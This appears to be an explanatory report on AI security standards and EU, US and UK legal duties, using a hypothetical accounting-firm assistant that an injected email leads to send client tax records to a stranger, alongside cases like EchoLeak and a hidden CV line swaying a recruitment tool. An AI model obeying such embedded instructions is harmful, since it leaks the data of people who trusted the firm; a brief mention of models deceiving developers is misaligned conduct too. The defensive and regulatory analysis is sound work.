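The European Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024 and then missed the deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) made a new request covering ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It gave CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks, until August 31, 2025, and they missed that deadline too.

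CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures that CEN and CENELEC then took to speed up the work. A new drafting group would help to finish the texts, and a standard with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. If it did, the committee would not address comments from the enquiry until the next version. If CEN and CENELEC take this route with prEN 18282, a gap that an expert pointed out in June 2026 could remain in the published standard. That may be better than waiting another year for a standard, provided the next version comes soon.

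EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the Commission cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard describes how a provider should organise its work, so following it creates no presumption that a product is secure.

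The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated that month. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which most LLM tools use. It instead points providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

The delays were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's current request expires on February 28, 2027, so it may have to extend the request or issue another.

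### Work by NIST, OWASP and ISO

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports standards written by industry, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. In a separate request for information, NIST asked companies and researchers which threats agents face and how to measure an agent's security. It also published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and track their actions. These documents gather evidence and propose work, so a developer cannot comply with them as it can with ETSI's standard.

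If the office assistant logs in with the employee's own credential, the mail server can't distinguish its actions from hers. If the assistant had a separate identity, the firm could give it fewer permissions than she has and see afterwards which of them opened a suspicious link. But a separate identity cannot solve the confusable deputy problem, because when the assistant obeys a stranger's email, the request still comes from the genuine assistant and passes every identity check.

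OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* covers the next step, in which a program decides whether to allow the action. It defines "hooks" in agent platforms, which are points where other software can apply a policy while the agent is running. The accounting firm could run its rule for outgoing email at such a hook, and could keep the same rule if it later switched to another platform that supported the standard.

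The Agent Control Standard gives the firm a place to put the rule, but the firm still has to write a good one. The standard is also very new. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) reports that version 0.1.0 came out under an open licence on May 27, 2026. Fogel's company, Pillar, sells AI security products and was a founding contributor to the standard. OWASP is not a recognised standards body, so the Agent Control Standard is closer to a shared technical specification than to a standard in the EU's sense.

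ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI in general. An auditor checking the accounting firm against it would look at how the firm assigns responsibility and handles risks, rather than try to attack the assistant. The European Commission requested EN 18286 because it decided that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks, and prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from the ISO draft. However, ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it won't give an auditor requirements to check.

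### An injected email under ETSI's standard

ETSI's standard is the only finished document in the table that sets security requirements specifically for AI systems. Suppose the accounting firm's assistant complies with it, and a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to open a web address containing a client's tax number. The table shows the requirements most relevant to this attack, with ETSI's numbering.

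| Requirement | Evidence an auditor could ask for | How a compliant tool could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1) | A threat analysis that covers instructions hidden in mail | The firm may have decided to accept the remaining risk |
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Design documents and test results | ETSI does not set a level of resistance |
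| Give the system only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6) | A list of permissions, with a reason for each | Opening web pages is one of the assistant's functions |
| Check and clean data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | The filter's settings and error rates | The filter may miss an email that looks like ordinary business |
| Test before release and before deployment (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2) | Dated reports that name the version of the model | The testers may have used a fixed list of known attacks |
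| If human oversight is a safeguard, support it with technical measures (5.1.4-3) | Records of what the employee saw and approved | The developer may not have made opening a link subject to approval |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | The entry for the request to the attacker's address | The entry appears only once the data has gone |

A compliant tool could therefore leak the tax number. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even with controls in place. Microsoft already had an injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites when researchers found EchoLeak, so it could probably have shown an auditor evidence for several of these rows.

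The requirement on permissions would probably do the most good, because it limits what a deceived model can do. If the firm had bought the assistant only to summarise mail, an auditor could object to its web access. But the developer decides what the product does, and once that includes opening web pages, the permission is justified. So the requirement works well against access that somebody granted by accident, but does little about a feature that is itself dangerous.

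The threat analysis has a different weakness. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but none of the requirements name it. The standard's examples of attacks to consider are data poisoning and two techniques for learning about a model's training data. A careless developer could cover all three without considering an injection attack like the stranger's email, though a careful auditor would notice the gap because ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include injection.

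ETSI also lets operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls. This is realistic, because every security budget has a limit. But it means the firm decides how much risk to accept with the client's tax number, and the client has no say.

### Requiring a process or a result

Most of ETSI's requirements concern processes, such as testing the tool or documenting its data. The standard sets no numerical limit on how often a tool may fail, such as "no more than one injected email in 1,000 may cause the assistant to send out client data".

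Process requirements suit a chatbot as well as a medical scanner, an auditor can check them from records, and they remain usable when attackers invent new methods. But two assistants can both comply even when one is a hundred times easier to fool than the other, and the accounting firm could not tell them apart by their certificates.

The Commission's request allows both approaches. Specifications can be based on technology, process or methodology, and the request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" only "where applicable". The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. Such criteria need not include a maximum attack success rate. They could instead cover whether the tester used an adaptive attack, which can also be checked objectively.

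A maximum success rate for attacks is hard to set because the rate depends on the attacker. A laboratory can certify that a door will resist fire for thirty minutes because fire doesn't adapt to the door, but attackers can adapt to a defence. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Under a standard that allowed 5%, the same product would pass the first test and fail the second.

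The number of tries matters just as much. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in more than twice as many scenarios with 320 tries as with 150. A usable threshold would therefore have to specify the attacker's skill, the number of tries and what the attacker knows about the defence. The cybersecurity draft's clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge is a good start.

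Even a well-specified test would soon go out of date. Real attackers would outpace the fixed one in the standard, and developers could train their models on the published test until they passed it. The Commission's definition of "state of the art" adds to the problem because it refers to what practitioners already accept as good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". The strongest automated attackers of 2026 might therefore not qualify for years.

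Verifying a low limit on the success rate of attacks also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts that all fail. Automated tools can run that many, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack tested and may not hold for a new version of the model. ETSI recommends new security tests after a major update but does not require them.

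It is easier for a standard to require results from the software around the model than from the model itself. A standard could forbid an assistant from sending text from a client's file to any address the firm has not approved, whatever the model outputs. A tester could replace the model with a program that always requests the forbidden action and check whether any of the text gets out. The tester would still have to think of every route out of the system, and OpenAI's developers missed several when they isolated ChatGPT's containers.

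A standard for the model itself could require developers to publish their results on a common test rather than reach a pass mark. An independent body could update the test's attacks every few months without revising the standard, much as Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition each quarter. ETSI currently only recommends that developers share their test findings with the organisations that run their tools. If ETSI required this and specified the type of attacker and the number of tries, the accounting firm could at least compare two assistants before buying one.

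## Legal duties in the European Union

Four EU laws may apply to a company when an LLM tool leaks data. Unlike voluntary standards, these laws are binding. More than one can apply to the same leak because each regulates something different. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Resistance to attacks; protection of the model; incident reports | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028; model rules since August 2025 |
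| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Secure design; repair of vulnerabilities; reports of attacks | Reporting since September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 |
| GDPR | Organisations that use personal data, and companies that process it for them | Security appropriate to the risk; notice of breaches | In application since 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers | Compensation for damage from defective products | Member states must have national laws in place by December 9, 2026 |

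### Cybersecurity of high-risk systems

The AI Act sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders' attempts "to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against five kinds of problem, such as poisoned training data, all of which the draft standard prEN 18282 covers at length. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its general rule clearly covers a hidden line in a CV that makes a recruitment tool recommend the applicant.

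*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can also change without an attacker, for example because real data differ from the training data. Article 15 covers such errors and faults in a separate paragraph on robustness, so a provider can't meet the cybersecurity rule just by showing that its recruitment tool copes well with badly scanned CVs.

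Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Buyers of high-risk systems may therefore get some of the information that the accounting firm lacks about its assistant.

### Why an office assistant is usually not high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive, and it does not include summarising email or searching a shared drive.

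The exemption depends on what the provider says the assistant is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its documents present it as suitable for almost any work and don't consistently exclude the listed uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. The Commission published the guidelines in May as a draft for comment, and they are not binding.

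A use listed in Annex III stays within it even if a person approves each decision or several linked agents share the work. If the software company has ruled out using the assistant for recruitment and the accounting firm sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the firm may take on the provider's duties under the high-risk rules.

The classification depends on the tool's purpose, not on how much data it can reach. Article 15 therefore covers a program that sorts CVs, even if it has no internet access, but not the accounting firm's assistant, which can read every client's tax file and open web pages. This makes sense for a law aimed at unfair decisions about people, but it is a poor guide to which tools could leak the most data.

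### What the postponement changed

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Official Journal dates the regulation July 8, 2026. (The European Parliament's research service gives May 29, which is before either institution's final vote.)

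The Commission had proposed the delay. According to the regulation's preamble, standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. Keeping the original date risked raising companies' costs by more than the two institutions thought justified.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. She is largely right about cybersecurity, since the regulation didn't change the text of Article 15. People who want stronger protection could also object to the delay, because it gives providers of Annex III systems sixteen more months before they must comply.

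The case for waiting is reasonable, because a provider would have struggled to show compliance in August 2026, when the Commission had not yet cited any standard for high-risk AI. But the extra time helps only if the cybersecurity standard arrives well before December 2027. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. The final law has fixed dates, so another late standard would create the same problem.

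The regulation also exempts systems already on sale before the deadline, as long as their design does not change significantly. For example, a provider that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. If it does, the provider has a reason to keep an older model that is easier to fool.

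All providers and deployers, including the accounting firm, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. A change to the regulation clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Teaching employees that an email can contain instructions for the assistant would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### Providers of the most capable models

Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must:

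- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duties apply whether the provider offers the model alone or inside another product. The company behind the accounting firm's assistant may therefore use a model whose provider has these duties, even though the assistant is not high-risk.

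This gives the firm only limited protection. The last duty concerns the security of the model, such as preventing theft of its weights. A provider could guard the weights well and still leave customers' stored prompts exposed, which would mainly be a matter for data-protection law. The adversarial tests could include prompt injection, but their purpose is to find risks with effects across the EU, and a leak from one small firm is unlikely to have such effects.

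The AI Office alone supervises most tools that come from the same corporate group as their model. The firm's assistant and its model come from separate companies, so a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software sold on its own. If an assistant comes with a desktop program or phone app, it is probably a product, and the remote processing it needs to work counts as part of it. An assistant used only through a browser is more likely to be a service outside the Act, although the NIS2 Directive covers many cloud companies. The line between product and service is unclear enough that the European Commission covered remote processing in its July 2026 guidance, which contains 67 practical examples. The Commission's *Commission publishes new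 guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding.

From December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, choose secure default settings and limit the ways an attacker can reach the product. They must also keep a list of the product's components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years.

The Act's ban on selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" will be awkward to apply to LLM tools, because everybody in the field knows that models can follow instructions from strangers. Read literally, the ban could cover any agent that reads outside email. The Act links the requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so authorities will probably read it more narrowly. They could expect the manufacturer to block specific attack routes, such as the automatically loaded image in EchoLeak,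 and to limit the harm a manipulated model can do.

The reporting duties already apply, including to products that were on sale before the Act. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One is a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and the other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

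1. **Within 24 hours:** an early warning.
2. **Within 72 hours:** a fuller notification.
3. **Later:** a final report, due 14 days after a fix or other remedy for an exploited vulnerability is available, or one month after the fuller notification of a severe incident.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. EchoLeak, a research demonstration, would probably not have met this test. The reporting duty therefore covers attacks that someone has noticed, but not most of the flaws researchers report privately.

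A high-risk system that falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions. The provider must still address accuracy and robustness separately.

The first supporting standard, which appeared on November 18, 2026, sets out general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its use. The European Commission expects more than thirty others, some with detailed requirements for particular types of product. Its software examples are operating systems, browsers and password managers. A general standard will help developers organise their security work, but it won't specify how well an assistant has to resist hidden instructions.

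### Security and breach notices under the GDPR

The GDPR applies however the tool is classified under the AI Act. The accounting firm is normally the controller of its clients' records, because it decides why and how to use them. The software company is the firm's processor, and the model provider is usually another processor, working for the software company.

Article 32 requires all of them to provide security appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in a case about data stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency. It ruled that the theft did not in itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. The court also accepted that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage eligible for compensation.

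Under the ruling, the accounting firm cannot defend itself by blaming the stranger who wrote the email. It would need evidence that it took sensible precautions, such as a list of the assistant's permissions and a reason for each. Its position would be weak if the assistant could send client files to any address and nobody had considered whether it needed that ability.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach broadly enough to include an unauthorised disclosure by a tool that was using its own valid login. The firm, as controller, must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, Article 34 also requires the firm to tell the people affected without undue delay. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no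 limit in hours.

According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, a controller becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If a processor discovers the breach, the controller normally becomes aware of it when the processor tells it. A slow processor can therefore delay the start of the controller's 72-hour reporting period, though the delay may violate the processor's own duty.

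### Whether a model contains personal data

Models can memorise personal details from their training data, which raises the question of whether the weights are personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that an LLM does not store personal data, because its weights contain only fragments of words and the relationships between them.

The Board took a less permissive view in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through prompts, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

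The Board's approach fits the evidence better. Subramani and colleagues extracted a share of contact details from one open model that is hard to call insignificant. They did so by giving the model the text that preceded those details, however, and an authority would have to decide how likely an outsider is to have that text. A commercial model with good filters might pass the same tests.

Two later court rulings are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for a recipient that can't. A company that downloads a model could try to argue that it is such a recipient. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law. That case involved famous texts and a different law,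 but it weakens the claim that weights contain only statistical relationships.

If a model contains personal data, a theft of its weights could be a breach that the provider has to report within 72 hours. People could also ask the provider to erase their details from the model. The Board expects organisations that deploy a model, such as the accounting firm, to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

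### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. Software counts as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it in the cloud, so the directive covers browser-based tools that the Cyber Resilience Act may miss. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

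A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, and a missing security update can be a defect. An attacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective.

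The directive gives much weaker protection against leaks. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The preamble distinguishes destroying or corrupting data from leaking it. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant delete a client's family photographs, the client may have a claim against the manufacturer. The client probably has to rely on the GDPR if the instruction makes the assistant send the photographs to a stranger instead, unless the leak causes damage that the directive covers.

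The new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An assistant that the accounting firm bought last year may still fall under the old directive.

### One injected email under all four laws

Suppose that on Monday, December 14, 2026, an email with a hidden instruction makes the accounting firm's AI assistant send the tax records of 200 clients to a stranger. An employee finds the transfer in a log at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. At 2 p.m. she gives the software company enough evidence to show that it was an attack. The assistant comes with a desktop program, so it is probably a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

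| Who must report | To whom | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Data-protection authority | Saturday, 10 a.m. | The leak may put people's rights at risk |
| Accounting firm | Affected clients | Without undue delay | The risk to them is likely to be high |
| Software company | National incident response team and ENISA | Early warning by Thursday, 2 p.m.; notification by Saturday, 2 p.m.; final report later | The attack exploited a vulnerability in the product or caused a severe incident |
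| Software company | Affected users of the assistant | No fixed number of hours | Same as above |
| Model provider | AI Office | Without undue delay | The model has systemic risk, and the leak counts as a serious incident involving it |

The accounting firm's leak meets both conditions because tax records contain incomes, addresses and identity numbers, which a criminal could use for fraud. The firm should therefore notify both the authority and the clients. It can send the authority an incomplete report on Saturday and add details later. If the software company had discovered the leak first, it would have had to tell the accounting firm without undue delay.

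The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This makes it difficult for the software company to argue that the assistant has no vulnerability on the grounds that every language model can follow a stranger's instruction. Even if that argument succeeded, a leak of 200 tax records could still be a severe incident.

The model provider's duty is the least certain. The AI Act counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, and data protection is one of those rights. But the provider may never hear about the leak, and the email succeeded partly because the software company let the assistant send files outside the firm. The AI Act does not require the firm or the software company to report anything, because the assistant is not high-risk. If the assistant were high-risk and the rules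 for such systems already applied, its provider would generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority.

The Product Liability Directive creates no reporting duty and probably gives the clients no claim for the leak alone. Under the GDPR, the clients could seek compensation from the firm, and from the software company if it had failed in its duties as a processor. A client's losses from fraud can count as damage, but the client would have to show that this leak caused the fraud.

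The overlap between the firm's report and the software company's is mostly useful. The data-protection authority learns from the firm whose records leaked and how those people might be affected. The incident response team learns from the software company how the attack worked, which could help protect other customers of the same assistant. If the assistant ran only in a browser, the software company might not have to report. The data-protection authority would then have to recognise from a small firm's leak that many others were in danger.

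The largest gap, which the Medicare breach also exposed, is that every reporting deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the problem. If the employee had not looked at the log, none of these reports would have been due. The GDPR's general security duty may require a firm with sensitive data to monitor its assistant, but the law doesn't specify how often anyone must read the logs.

### Proposals to change the reporting rules

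None of these deadlines has changed yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed further amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify a data-protection authority of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to create a high risk. Companies could also use a single portal for reports under several laws.

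The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, which would leave the question about memorised details unchanged. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis from November 3, stresses that the position by itself has not changed any right or obligation.

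Under the Commission's version, the accounting firm would still have to report the leak of tax records, but it would have until Sunday morning. The higher threshold would matter more for small leaks. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send one client's appointment time to a stranger, the firm would probably no longer have to tell the authority. That would reduce paperwork, but the authority would lose an early sign of an attack that might also work on other customers' assistants.

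## Legal duties and liability in the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a comprehensive law on AI security. Companies have duties under older laws on consumer protection, privacy and negligence, and the largest AI developers also have duties under a few newer laws. Suppose the accounting firm also has offices in California and London that use the same assistant.

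### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

Congress banned unfair and deceptive business practices long before personal computers existed, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used the ban against poor data security for more than twenty years. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel company Wyndham that weak security can be an unfair practice. Hackers had entered Wyndham's systems three times. The court expected a company to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security.

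Deception is often easier to prove than inadequate security. If the software company advertises that client files never leave the firm's account, but the assistant can send them to any web address, the FTC can act on the false promise without deciding how much security was enough. Liability for false promises also gives companies a reason to promise very little.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. A typical case ends with an order, often lasting twenty years, that requires a security programme and outside assessments. The company pays penalties if it breaks the order. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because its general instruction to have reasonable security was too vague to enforce.

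### State laws on breaches and security

All fifty states require companies to tell people about certain data breaches. Since January 2026, California has required this notice within 30 days of discovery, with some exceptions. Most of these laws list the data they cover, such as a name combined with a Social Security or bank account number. A leaked chat about a client's divorce might therefore require no notice, although the GDPR would treat it as personal data.

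California lets consumers sue larger businesses over some data breaches caused by a lack of reasonable security. Each consumer can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss.

State attorneys general can enforce security duties too. Willkie's *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023 data breach* (2026) describes a suit accusing the genetic testing company of failing to take "basic steps" to protect customers. An intruder got into about 14,000 accounts whose owners had reused passwords, then took data on nearly 7 million people by exploiting a coding error in a feature for finding relatives. A stolen login to an LLM tool that searches a whole company's files could similarly expose far more than one person's data.

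### Rules for health and finance

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. A hospital needs a special contract with an LLM provider before giving it these records, and must tell patients about a breach within 60 days. Because HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the data, it generally doesn't protect laboratory results that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot.

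The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers many financial businesses other than banks, including tax preparers. The accounting firm's California office would have to follow the rule if it prepares clients' tax returns. The rule requires a written security programme, access limited to what people need, and checks on outside suppliers. Businesses must also report to the FTC within 30 days if someone obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without permission. A leak of 200 tax records would fall below that threshold, though state law could still require the firm to tell its clients.

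The Safeguards Rule probably matters more for this firm than any AI law, even though it doesn't mention LLM tools. An office that let an assistant open every client's file and send data anywhere would struggle to show that it had restricted access to client data.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

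Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

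Neither law would help much with the accounting firm's assistant, since a leak of tax files is not a catastrophe in this sense. SB 53 might not require a developer to report even a serious break-in by an AI agent. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer can also be reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

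### Attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Congress could override state AI laws by passing its own. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, that would block state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe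 models* (2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

A national law would spare companies from following many different state rules, but it could replace strong duties with weaker ones. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thinks the House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The effect on security would depend partly on whether Congress blocked only state laws written for AI or also general state laws on deception and nuisance, which California is now using against OpenAI.

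### The United Kingdom

British data protection law still closely resembles the GDPR, so the London office has much the same duties to secure personal data and report breaches to the data-protection regulator. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The regulator can fine suppliers as well as the organisations they serve. In March 2025 it fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million over a ransomware attack on its health and care business. The attackers got in through a customer account without two-factor authentication. Advanced was processing the data for its customers, much as the accounting firm's software supplier does.

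The UK government's cyber security code for AI, which ETSI used as the starting point for its standard, is voluntary. The regulator can't fine a firm merely for ignoring the code, but could consult it when judging whether the firm's security was appropriate.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would revise 2018 rules for essential services and some digital ones, including cloud computing. As introduced, it would extend the rules to data centres and to medium-sized and large companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ministers would settle many details in later regulations. The accounting firm would be outside these rules, but its software supplier might be covered if it were large enough and counted as a cloud or IT management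 company.

### How much care is reasonable

Many of these duties depend on what is "reasonable", and so does the law of negligence, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A precaution is owed when its cost is less than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

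B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the accounting firm could require an employee to approve every message the assistant sends outside the office, which would cost $40,000 a year in staff time. Without this step, the firm has a 2% chance each year of a breach that costs $5 million.

P × L = 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

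The expected loss is more than twice the cost of the precaution, so on these figures the firm would be negligent to skip it. It would not be negligent if P were below 0.8%, because the expected loss on $5 million would then be less than the precaution's $40,000 cost.

The calculation assumes that the approval step stops every breach. If employees approve requests without reading them and catch only a third of the attacks, the step prevents an expected loss of about $33,000 and no longer passes the test.

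The probability of a breach is the hardest number to find, because tests such as the Gray Swan competition measure how often an attempt succeeds but not how many attempts a particular firm will receive. The table assumes each hostile email has an independent 0.5% chance of causing the breach, the success rate against the competition's most resistant model.

| Hostile emails a year | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss | Expected saving if the step stops half of breaches |
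|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| 4 | 2.0% | $99,000 | $50,000 |
| 40 | 18.2% | $908,000 | $454,000 |

The step costs more than it saves at one email a year, but at four it is worthwhile even if it stops only half of the breaches. The firm probably doesn't know which row describes it, since it may not notice the emails that fail.

The firm still has to take care when it is uncertain about P. Suppose its security adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that P is only 0.2% and a 30% chance that it is 5%. The more likely figure gives an expected loss of $10,000, well below the cost of approval. But the probability-weighted average is 1.64%, which gives an expected loss of $82,000. The firm should therefore add the step, even though its adviser thinks it will probably prove unnecessary.

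The loss also has to include harm to others. If $4.5 million of the $5 million would fall on clients, a firm that counted only its own $500,000 would calculate an expected loss of $10,000 and wrongly skip the step.

Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. The formula helps to explain their answers, but they rarely calculate it. Clients also face obstacles before a court considers what was reasonable. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone is not enough to claim damages in federal court. In England, the High Court rejected a negligence claim in 2021 over a cyberattack on the retailer DSG because data protection law already imposed a duty. A client of the London office would therefore normally sue under that law.

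### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A published standard can help a court decide what care was reasonable. If the assistant leaked a client's file through a web connection it didn't need, the client's lawyer could cite ETSI's requirement to limit permissions. The lawyer could use it to show that experts had recognised the precaution before the leak and thought ordinary companies could take it. The firm could defend itself by producing its threat analysis and test reports to show that it had followed the same standard.

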